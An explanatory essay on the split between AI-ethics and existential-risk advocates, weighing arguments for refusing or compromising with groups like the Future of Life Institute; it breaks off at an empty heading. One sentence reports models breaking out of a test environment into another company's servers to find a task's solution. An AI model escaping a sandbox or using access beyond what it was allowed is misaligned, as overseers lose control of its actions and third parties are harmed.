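# Refusing or Working with Existential-Risk Organisations: Effects on AI Policy

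## The groups, the quarrel and the choices open to an advocate

Existential-risk organisations are research, advocacy and funding bodies whose main stated aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Several now work mostly on artificial intelligence and lobby governments about it. Other advocates came to AI policy for different reasons, such as biased software, surveillance, working conditions or the effect of chatbots on children. Some of them refuse to work with existential-risk organisations, while others sign letters with them, take their money or bargain with them over the text of bills. Each choice depends on a guess about what gives an advocate more influence over how companies build AI and how governments regulate it.

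### The groups

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit with offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington. It makes grants, lobbies and runs public campaigns. The mission statement in its *About us* covers biotechnology and nuclear technology as well as AI. Its money comes from an endowment that the programmer Vitalik Buterin created with a large unconditional gift in 2021. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, has a narrower focus. According to its *About us*, it does technical research, trains newcomers to the field and advises policymakers and company leaders, all to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI.

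Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds many of these groups. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that for most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to a press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025), it has given more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014. Its AI fund has made over 570 grants for technical safety research, policy work and the training of new researchers, according to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*. Some grantees have depended on it heavily. VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* (2023) reported that it provided over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding, though that figure is now three years old.

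Present-harms advocates, whose main concern is the harm AI already does, are a looser group. The AI Now Institute studies the power of large technology companies and argues for curbing it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, after a disputed departure from Google, to do research outside the industry's control. Trade unions bargain over automation and monitoring at work. Child-safety groups campaign on chatbots and abusive imagery, and civil-rights groups on discrimination in policing, hiring and credit. Most unions and civil-rights groups are much older than the AI debate and answer to members or constituents for whom AI is one worry among several, so when they consider an alliance on AI, they also have other causes that need their influence.

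Suffering-focused groups are small and less well known. They prioritise preventing severe suffering, including in the far future, over ensuring that humanity survives. Staff at one such group, the Center on Long-Term Risk, write in *About us* that their primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, including that of animals and possible artificial minds. They hold that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. A group with these values can want the same rule on AI as the Center for AI Safety, but for a different reason. The two can also disagree sharply, since a suffering-focused group would consider it a disaster if humanity survived and suffering multiplied. The Center on Long-Term Risk commits itself to "a strong focus on cooperation" with people of other values, so a group like this faces a practical choice between refusing to work with existential-risk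 organisations and compromising with them.

### Three ideas that come apart

Critics often treat existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism as a single creed. Longtermism, a term that dates only from 2017, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. A more demanding version, strong longtermism, holds that it is *the* key priority. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it has been a major funder of work on existential risk.

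A person can hold any of these without the others. Somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone within twenty years has reason enough to act for the sake of people alive now, without any opinion about the distant future. A longtermist may care less about extinction than about values or political institutions that could become permanent. An effective altruist may work on neither. Coefficient Giving, for example, raised over $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning. The funder explains in *Worldview Diversification* that it has no neutral grounds for choosing a single moral outlook to guide all its giving.

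The Future of Life Institute is hard to classify. Its staff flatly deny any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, yet its mission statement appeals to people "who have yet to be born". The two are compatible, since many people care about future generations without being longtermists. A sceptic may still want to check its donors, staff and past statements, which may suggest different answers. Advocates will exclude different organisations depending on whether they refuse to work with longtermists, refuse effective-altruist money or refuse to work with anybody who puts extinction risk first.

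### How "ethics" and "safety" became rival camps

Both "AI safety" and "AI ethics" became recognisable research fields in the mid-2010s, according to a short history in *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). Safety researchers began with alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend, and drew on warnings by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines more capable than humans. Ethics researchers came out of an older tradition of studying what algorithms do to society. Their field grew once companies and public agencies put systems into use and the harm became visible. Two conferences, AIES and FAccT, became its main venues.

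Outsiders could easily miss the division. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing expert, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that Aaronson had thought until a few months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, and then learned that the two communities "despise each other". The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and other researchers objected that it was putting speculative risks ahead of actual harm.

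Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected each side's grievances in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. People on the ethics side accuse the safety side of exaggerating what the technology can do, drawing its members from a narrow elite, and pulling money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. People on the safety side reply that their critics dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, and often with an insult. The underlying factual disagreement is over whether developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Safety researchers tend to think they will, while ethics researchers tend to think this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. People who consider the danger negligible will naturally see money spent on preventing it as wasted.

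Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side and that safety researchers seldom objected to ethics researchers' work. He says his own sympathies lie with safety, and his comparison covers only one kind of hostility. Bristow and colleagues record complaints of another kind, from ethics researchers whose concerns others dismissed as "pet issues" and some of whom suffered professionally for raising them. The safety side also has little need to ask others to stop talking, because it already has ministers' attention.

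The groups' names are misleading. Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" doesn't describe only its opponents, and a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match is a safety problem in the ordinary sense. "Near-term" and "long-term" are misleading too. Bristow and colleagues point out that discrimination will last a long time, and Häggström that many experts had come to expect the decisive advances in AI within years rather than decades.

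The debate also has more than two camps. Accelerationists want AI built faster and regard both sides as obstacles. Open-source developers, security specialists, start-up investors and regulators have their own interests, and people who agree on the danger of rogue AI may disagree about open models or the power of large companies. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and sorted them by technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work, partly to avoid excluding people who fit neither camp. One clear tension in their results was over method. Technical researchers put less value on studies of human subjects and collaborated less across disciplines. Some of the coolness between the fields may therefore come more from differences in training than from disagreement about extinction risk.

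The organisations do not keep to their supposed sides either. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ lists addiction and psychological harm among children, autonomous weapons and job losses as harms that AI is causing today. The institute may list them out of conviction or to build a coalition, and an outsider probably cannot tell which. Either way, the list gives a child-safety group something specific to ask for.

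### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sort relations between the two fields into four modes, using two scales. Engagement measures how directly someone takes up the other side's positions, whether to attack or build on them. Integration measures how far someone combines both sides' concerns in one framework.

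Radical confrontation is a deliberate effort to discredit the other side, combining high engagement with low integration. Done well, it exposes whose evidence counts and how money determines which problems look serious. It can also turn into personal attacks and guesses about motive, as when safety researchers dismiss the whole ethics field as "AI capability deniers".

Disengagement is low on both scales. People in this mode decline to discuss the dispute, often in the name of neutrality or of getting on with technical work. This saves them time and may keep their funding out of a political fight, but the caricatures persist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that this was by far the most common mode in research papers. They define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also includes authors who had no occasion to mention the other field, so the category is much broader than political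 refusal.

In compartmentalized coexistence, integration is high and engagement is low. The two sides attend the same conferences or standards meetings and divide the work, with one taking fairness and the other alignment, but nobody asks how the two kinds of work relate. Problems that fall between them are neglected, and either side can borrow the other's language as cover without changing what it does. These are serious faults for researchers. A lobbyist may mind them less, because a bill needs votes more than a shared theory, and the arrangement lets a broad coalition approach a regulator together without first settling its philosophical differences.

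Critical bridging is high on both scales. It means openly stating which differences are irreconcilable while still cooperating on selected matters through structured debates, joint tests of AI systems or joint proposals for regulation. Bristow and colleagues similarly recommend that individuals act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when the other side is right.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for bridging research problems. They leave open whether anyone can or should bridge the communities themselves, and concede that bridging might weaken meaningful regulation in some settings. They also assume two camps to keep their dataset workable, and set aside private funding and lobbying, which they think may be the main causes of confrontation. These are large omissions for an advocate, who has to make decisions about signatures, funding and meetings, whereas the four modes describe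 attitudes to another field's ideas.

### What an advocate can refuse

Refusal is a deliberate decision not to sign, fund, be funded by, share a platform with or negotiate with an organisation. People usually speak of it as one stance, but it covers several acts, and public denunciation often comes along with them:

- An advocate can decline to sign a letter or joint statement. Few people notice an absent name unless its owner explains the absence.
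- An advocate can turn down money, or decline to give it. This is harder than it sounds where funds pass through intermediaries, because a group that avoids Coefficient Giving may still take a grant from one of its grantees.
- Staying off a shared platform means avoiding the other organisation's panels, press conferences and joint appearances before legislators. The purpose is often to avoid lending it respectability.
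- Refusing to negotiate means declining to trade support for changes in a bill. Such talks mostly happen in private, and so does the refusal.
- Denouncing an organisation in public goes beyond keeping away from it, since the speaker is trying to change how journalists, officials and other advocates treat it.

Any of these can happen without the others. A union could turn down a grant from an existential-risk funder but testify for a bill the funder supports. A scholar could attack longtermism in print and still negotiate with longtermists over rules for auditing AI systems. Existential-risk organisations face a similar choice about working with AI companies, and they choose differently. The Future of Life Institute takes no donations from these companies. The Center for AI Safety lists advising industry leaders among its activities, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed its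 2023 statement on AI risk.

Working together also comes in degrees. Two groups may back the same bill without ever speaking, which is neither refusal nor compromise. They may form a coalition in which each keeps all its demands. They compromise only if each gives up some of its demands in return for the other's support. Whether advocates should work with existential-risk organisations may well depend on which of these arrangements is meant.

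### What would count as influence

Advocates can affect AI policy at several points, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. They may influence which problems legislators and journalists take up, but a group can dominate the hearings on AI for a year without getting anything into law. They may also supply the votes that pass a bill or change its text, and a single clause that hardly anyone reads can change how thousands of employers behave. Once passed, even a strict law can fail because the regulator has no staff to enforce it. Companies may change their conduct under public pressure without any law, or keep it the same in spite of one. A coalition may also pass a law that does a great deal for one partner's cause and very little for the other's.

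The harder difficulty is knowing what would have happened if the advocate had chosen differently. Suppose a union joins an existential-risk organisation in supporting a state bill, and the bill passes with a clause protecting employees who report dangers. To credit the alliance, one would have to know whether the bill would have passed without the union, whether the sponsor had meant to include the clause anyway, and what the union would otherwise have done with its time. If the union stays out and the bill dies, its support might have saved the bill, or its absence might have left room for a better one two years later.

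Comparing many cases helps only partly, because advocates do not choose their partners at random. They are more likely to join coalitions that already seem likely to win, which makes alliances look more effective than they are. Groups that turn to unlikely allies only once they are losing can have the opposite effect on the comparison. The effects of refusal are also hard to measure, because its supporters often hope for slow changes, such as in whom officials regard as an expert, that don't show up in roll-call votes. The two approaches may also depend on each other, if a legislator makes concessions to advocates who bargain because he fears those who refuse.

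Events also happen close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, two open letters warned of catastrophe, and press coverage of AI risk surged. Häggström, discussing an early attempt to trace how this affected the standing of AI ethics, noted that other changes at the same time ruled out any strong conclusion about cause.

The evidence includes survey experiments, counts of papers and funding, and studies of lobbying coalitions in causes other than AI. It also includes case histories from 2015 to late 2026 and testimony from participants, many of whom have a stake in which account is accepted.

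## Arguments for refusing to work with existential-risk organisations

Advocates who refuse to work with existential-risk organisations usually give several reasons at once. Four common ones are predictions that an alliance would draw attention away from present harms, make a harmful ideology respectable, benefit AI companies, and leave the smaller partner working on the larger partner's agenda. Evidence bears on all four predictions, and any of them could be false. The complicity objection does not depend on such predictions, because those who raise it consider certain partners unacceptable even if working with them would reduce harm.

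### Whether there was ever one field

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued in a July 2023 post that AI ethics and AI safety were never a single field. The post's title calls talk of a "schism" between them "ahistorical". People who call for cooperation tend to assume that the two sides belong together and have fallen out. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, describes a growing "schism" and proposes shared research programmes and venues to mend it. If Bender is right, an ethics researcher who keeps away from existential-risk organisations is not dividing a field, and whoever proposes a partnership has to explain what it would achieve.

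Bender is largely right that the two fields have separate origins. *Mind the Gap!* reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, which finds that researchers mostly connect with others in their own field. This doesn't prove that the origins were separate, because a single field that had split would look much the same. But separate origins are a poor guide to what advocates should do now. Trade unions and environmental groups don't share a field either, and they sometimes support the same bills. Bender's objection removes a presumption in favour of working together, but it doesn't provide a reason to refuse.

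### Distraction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews, and reconstructed it roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
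2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today.

An advocate of refusal must also believe that staying away would reduce such talk or weaken its effects. This is far from obvious, because existential-risk organisations can hold press conferences on their own.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly every link in this argument. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in AI policy because they are rich and well connected, as they are in other industries, and tobacco and energy executives used their position to play down dangers. Companies and politicians also respond to current problems. Google withdrew its Gemini image generator in February 2024 after it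 produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In the same year, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", though they concede that some distraction is possible. A company might talk only about abstract future systems to belittle current complaints. Priorities can also conflict over technical details. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may think that cleaning the data wouldn't help prevent this.

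Risto Uuk, one of the paper's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the paper's conclusion. The reasoning still deserves consideration, but some of its evidence is weak. One episode at Google cannot show how companies usually steer public debate. The paper also cites President Biden's executive order on AI to show that politicians were still paying attention to bias and fraud, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

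A simpler version of the argument, and one that is harder to dismiss, is that a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings and a minister's office only so many staff. If extinction risk takes up half of that capacity, less is left for problems such as wage theft by scheduling software. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, because a frightening risk can make people take an interest in AI's other dangers. This may well be true of the public. In a survey experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, warnings of extinction did not lower readers' concern about present harms. But a committee still has to divide a limited number of hearing days between these issues.

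The newest statement of the critics' case is *Whose Safety?*, in which Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook AI ethics. Ethics' share stayed at around 5–7%, and because the conferences grew, the annual number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Silva and Oduro nevertheless describe ethics as overshadowed. It might have grown faster without the boom in safety, but a count of papers can't show whether it would have. Most of the boom also had little to do with extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

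More troublingly, Silva and Oduro found that about 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and that no safety abstract names Black communities. This is partly because they generally classified work on social bias as ethics. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers about race, regardless of category, and found only three that described racial harm in the language of safety. Similarly, most companies' safety frameworks set no threshold at which discrimination would require the company to act, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

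This suggests that present harms could be neglected even if attention were not limited. If regulators adopt the companies' definition of safety, the rules can leave out discrimination without anyone having argued that it is unimportant. That is a good reason to contest the definition. It is less clear that it is a reason to avoid the people writing it, since a group that is absent cannot ask for additions.

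How much any distraction matters depends partly on how likely catastrophe is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that questions leading arguments for existential risk from AI, points out that such doubts make it more attractive to work on poverty, climate change and AI's immediate harms. But if the danger is considerable, a sensible legislature would shift some of its time from other issues to this one. An advocate therefore cannot tell whether attention is misplaced by counting hearings or papers.

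### Legitimation

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas behind the existential-risk movement as well as to its effect on the agenda. In a 2024 paper they group seven of these ideas under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, the older movements hope to use technology to surpass human limits, while the newer ones aim to reason well and do the most good. In the abstract, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to do most kinds of mental work, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid being held to account. Most of the abstract appears in *The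 TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR.

As a reason for refusal, the argument runs:

1. Existential-risk organisations promote an ideology that descends from eugenics and still carries its prejudices.
2. The more influence this ideology has, the more AI will harm marginalised people and concentrate power.
3. An organisation gains standing, and so influence, when respected outsiders work with it.
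4. So respected outsiders should not work with existential-risk organisations.

Gebru and Torres mainly explain why companies try to build AGI, whereas the Future of Life Institute has asked companies to stop. Their answer is that the promise of utopia and the threat of apocalypse come from the same belief in an all-powerful technology. Silva and Oduro add that fear of the apocalypse has spurred believers to build AGI before anyone else does. This fairly describes some AI companies, whose founders cited the dangers as a reason to build it first, but it fits organisations that campaign for a halt much less well.

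An idea's origins are also weak evidence about the people who hold it now. Bristow and colleagues remark that a research community can have objectionable origins and develop in a valuable direction, or the reverse, and that critics of TESCREAL acknowledge they are unsure how far AI developers and researchers endorse these ideologies. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all. Many people who work on existential risk hold few of the seven doctrines, and some hold none, since a person can fear extinction without being a longtermist. The Future of Life Institute's denial that it belongs to either longtermism or effective altruism doesn't prove much, but a critic still has to show that a particular organisation holds a particular objectionable view today.

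Some statements do lend critics support. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked by Democracy Now! in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The remark puts extinction ahead of everything else, but it doesn't suggest that some people's lives are worth more than others', as the charge of eugenics requires. Silva and Oduro's better objection, which doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, is that by this reasoning harm to one part of humanity can never count as a catastrophe, however severe.

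Outsiders plausibly lend existential-risk organisations standing by working with them, but how much depends on who the outsiders are and what they do. Nobel laureates and company chiefs already sign these organisations' open letters, so another professor adds little. A civil-rights group or a large union would bring a kind of public support that the organisations mostly lack. The groups whose refusal could do the most damage could therefore also ask the most in return for joining. Standing also comes mainly from visible acts. A joint press conference confers a good deal, but a private negotiation over the wording of a bill confers almost none, so an advocate who fully accepts this argument could still negotiate privately.

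### Corporate benefit

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who is director of research at Gebru's institute, direct their criticism at the industry. In *The AI Con* (2025) they divide enthusiasts into "boosters", who promise a world run by benign machines, and "doomers", who warn of machines that will kill us. Both, they think, overlook real harm in the present. An interview with KQED presents the two groups as flip sides of the same coin, and the review in Scroll.in explains why this would suit the industry: a quasi-religious faith in the technology dominates debate, and companies keep control of how it develops. The argument for refusal is then:

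1. Anyone who warns that AI could destroy humanity implies that AI companies' products are immensely powerful or soon will be.
2. That belief attracts customers, investors and recruits, and it turns lawmakers towards hypothetical systems and towards rules that large companies can live with.
3. Existential-risk organisations spread the belief.
4. So anyone who helps these organisations also helps the companies.

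There is some support for the commercial part. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that OpenAI and others adopted the term AGI in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence, and that the term later became central to their marketing. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, adds that existential risk costs a company nothing in the near term, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and lost profits won't matter if nobody survives. A copyright claim or a labour dispute is much more expensive. Bender and Hanna also doubt the sincerity of people who profess concern for humanity's future. The magazine Eye quotes their complaint that such people should be building political support for cutting carbon emissions, but that there is instead a rush towards larger models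 that use more energy.

The political part is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues think it would be risky for a company to frighten people about its own products, because frightened legislators tend to regulate. Critics also complain both that existential-risk talk leads to burdensome rules only the largest companies can afford, and that it helps these companies avoid regulation. These complaints are in tension, but each could be true of a different bill. A licence with high fixed costs favours incumbents, while a rule that applies only to the most expensive training runs burdens them and spares their smaller rivals. A ban on such runs would be hard on any leading developer. Advocates can judge who would benefit from a bill better by reading it than by knowing that its supporters fear extinction.

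Some critics would accept less than a boycott. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real, and so helps enable the harm these companies do. An existential-risk organisation could make that admission while giving up very little.

### Whether warnings about capability are hype

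*The AI Con* goes further and says belief in powerful AI is false. Bender's scepticism rests on the thesis that a model trained only on the form of text, without contact with the things words refer to, cannot in principle learn meaning. Many writers have turned this into a claim about ability, arguing that chatbots are merely autocomplete and that warnings about what they might do are therefore hype.

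The abilities of AI systems in late 2026 refute that claim. AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. In 2026, models that OpenAI was still developing broke out of a restricted test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, where they looked for the solution to a task they had been set. The philosophical thesis about meaning may still be true, because no improvement in performance could contradict it. For the same reason, it doesn't help legislators predict what these systems will be able to do next year.

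Two of the critics' arguments don't depend on the claim about hype. The first is that powerful AI will not necessarily kill everyone, and how likely it is to do so remains in dispute. The second is that even true statements about AI's power can advertise the companies' products, since a company gains when people believe its product is powerful and gains even more when it is. An advocate who accepts that AI is very capable can therefore still worry about giving the companies publicity, but can't dismiss existential-risk organisations as having fallen for a sales pitch.

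The issue became a public quarrel on the American left in February 2026. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans wrote that the left had convinced itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore at once. The article quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* describing chatbots as devices that rearrange or predict text, and traces the view to a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues that called language models "stochastic parrots". Kagan-Kans suggests the view spread partly because researchers who expected fast progress moved to companies, where the computing power was, so people who trust universities and distrust companies hear mainly from sceptics.

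Kagan-Kans worries most that calling AI a bubble makes people passive, because nobody needs to regulate or prepare for something that will burst by itself. *n+1* predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, but within weeks three companies released markedly better models. Others on the left had made the same complaint before. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* argued that the left was giving up its chance to shape a technology that could remake society.

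Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that Americans are routinely more concerned than enthusiastic about AI in polls. Local coalitions have often stopped data centres, and the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to keep studios from using AI to undermine their jobs. Merchant gives much of the credit to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on workers, energy use and artists, and some to AI executives who have frightened people on their own. He also raises the suspicion that those who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate. Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, found the rebuttals thoughtful but still thought progressives risked losing the political battle.

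Kagan-Kans mostly describes what left-wing intellectuals believe about the technology, while Merchant mostly describes public opinion and campaigns. Both can be right, because a union doesn't need a theory of machine understanding to bargain over scripts. Merchant's evidence shows that critics of AI can build popular movements on labour and energy without adopting the existential-risk movement's concerns. It doesn't show that they would have done worse with that movement's help. Popular campaigns also don't always produce laws. California's governor vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, one of Merchant's examples, in 2025.

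Beliefs about AI's capabilities also affect which policies advocates ask for. In an interview with Merchant for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman said that if companies were only using AI as an excuse for job cuts and the technology then failed, the problem would probably end fairly quickly. People who expect this have little reason to negotiate over rules for the most advanced systems, while those who expect the systems to keep improving have more reason to, even if they care only about workers' jobs.

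### Absorption

AlgorithmWatch accepts much more of the existential-risk case than Bender and Hanna do. Loi and colleagues write that it takes long-term risks seriously, including those from highly powerful AI, but rejects AGI as the sole focus. They agree with longtermists that future people matter, and they are open to borrowing quantitative and forecasting methods. But they object to treating AGI as inevitable, because that turns a political choice about whether to build it into a technical problem of how to make it safe. They also object to putting numbers on expert guesses, because that gives an impression of precision. They argue that concentrating on extinction pushes aside rights and duties that don't fit into a calculation, though it looks neutral because nearly everyone opposes extinction.

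They do not call for a boycott. Their points about money and method do, however, supply most of an argument against close partnership:

1. In a joint effort, the partner with more money, staff and official contacts tends to set the agenda.
2. Existential-risk organisations usually have more of all three.
3. Their way of setting priorities puts extinction above any present harm.
4. So a present-harms group that joins them will end up working on their priorities.

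On resources, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Coefficient Giving had given to AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship through which it placed a staff member in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access, but it doesn't show what the fellow changed. Some groups also have political resources other than money and contacts. A union has members who vote, and a child-safety group has parents whom senators are reluctant to offend. Absorption is therefore a greater danger for a small research institute than for a union or a child-safety group.

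Loi and colleagues conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist frameworks dominate, because one side's method is bound to override the other's concerns. Longtermists often judge a policy by its expected value, the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a law reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. If a trillion people might live in the future, the law saves a million lives in expectation, and hardly any rule about hiring software could match that.

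But if we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same law saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which is a great deal but can be weighed against other things governments do. Many people who work on existential risk reason this way, or don't calculate at all. The complaint about inevitability also doesn't apply to every organisation, since one that asks governments to stop the development of AGI plainly thinks they can.

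A partner that puts extinction above everything else may still be a good one to bargain with. If it cares enormously about one clause in a bill and very little about the rest, it should be willing to concede the rest to get that clause, and a civil-rights group could get most of what it wanted. But the partner may drop the civil-rights clauses just as readily when a hostile legislator demands it. Absorption therefore seems most likely where the smaller group has no leverage over the larger one after the alliance begins, especially if one partner pays the other's salaries, since staff may learn what a funder likes even when the grant sets no conditions.

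### Complicity

An advocate might reject all four predictions and still refuse. The argument from complicity can be put like this:

1. There are wrongs that nobody may help to bring about or keep going, whatever they would gain by it.
2. Existential-risk organisations are engaged in such a wrong.
3. Working with them would help it along.
4. So nobody may work with them, even to win better laws.

The philosopher Avishai Margalit's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) gives a strict account of such wrongs. It defines a political compromise as rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one that treats people with cruelty and humiliation. Margalit argues that we must never make such compromises, even for the sake of peace. But he favours compromise in general and forbids only a small class of compromises. It is hard to see how a joint letter on AI or a deal over a state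 bill could be rotten in this sense. A critic might answer that AGI would create an inhuman regime and that existential-risk organisations are helping to bring it about. That answer relies on a forecast, which is implausible for groups that are trying to prevent AGI.

In their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. One of their cases is the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where aid agencies that fed the refugees also fed killers who controlled the camps. They argue that complicity always counts against an act, but that the good the act does can sometimes outweigh it.

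On this account, even somebody who accepts everything Gebru and Torres say should judge different kinds of cooperation differently. A union that independently supports the same bill as the Center for AI Safety contributes almost nothing to the ideology and shares none of its purpose. A scholar who takes a salary to promote longtermism contributes more. Refusal needs justifying too, because if a bill fails for lack of one more supporter, the people it would have protected lose that protection. Margalit's rule, where it applies, requires us to accept that loss, while Lepora and Goodin would have us weigh it.

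Evidence can show what an organisation's staff believe, what its money pays for and whether a partner's name made any difference, but not how much wrongdoing by a partner is too much or whether rights may be traded for results at all. People often mix predictions about an alliance's effects with moral objections to it. A critic may begin with the harm an alliance would do and end by calling the partner's ideas contemptible. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the critic would join if the alliance clearly reduced the harm. A critic who would join was making a prediction, to which the record of past alliances is relevant, but one who would still refuse has a moral objection that no record of success can answer.

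## Arguments for compromise, and when a bargain pays

Advocates who would join an alliance if it clearly reduced harm still have to judge whether it will. The main arguments for compromise come from philosophers and suffering-focused writers, few of whom had AI bills in mind. They start from the observation that groups with different top priorities usually also differ on what matters least, so each can often give up something it cares little about that the other values.

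### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor, and in return Paul stops eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has changed the other's moral views.

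Direct opponents can trade too. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to fight a gun-control bill and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to support it. If they both like Oxfam, they can give it the $2,000 instead. This can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the opposing donation to cancel half of their own, leaving a net $500 for their cause, so the trade is better if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

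Legislators routinely make similar exchanges. An independent senator with the deciding vote may support several government bills in return for the policy she cares about most. Advocacy groups can't vote on bills, but they can trade endorsements, testimony and their lobbyists' time.

Ord concedes that a trade may make things worse in the eyes of people outside it. This is a bigger problem for laws than for a deal between two friends about their diets, because a law binds everyone. For example, a union and an existential-risk organisation might each get a clause into a bill by agreeing to drop a third that protected migrants from errors in visa software. Trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop, and a lobbyist might add an outrageous demand to get something in return for dropping it.

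Many people seem willing in principle to trade with political opponents. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) reports two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans. Respondents imagined that they and a political opponent were each about to give $100 to opposing causes, but could agree to give the money to an uncontroversial cause instead. In the first survey, 86% accepted the deal when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and 73% when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. In the second, held in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83% accepted a deal over party donations. Strong partisans accepted less often than moderates (78% compared with 88%).

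People most often chose distrust of the other person's promise as their main reservation. On abortion, however, 329 people chose one of the two moral objections, that people should not make deals about beliefs or that the deal would betray their own beliefs, while 256 chose distrust.

The money was hypothetical, and respondents had no members or donors to answer to, so these figures are weak evidence of how a civil-rights group's board would vote. Two other results are more useful to advocates. Pelc told some respondents about vote trading in Congress, expecting this to make the deal seem normal, but it made them less willing to accept. An alliance may therefore lose a group more support if its members see it as horse-trading. Hearing that their opponent had agreed to the trade did not improve respondents' attitudes to the other party by a statistically significant amount, so one successful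 bargain may not end a feud.

### What each side can expect

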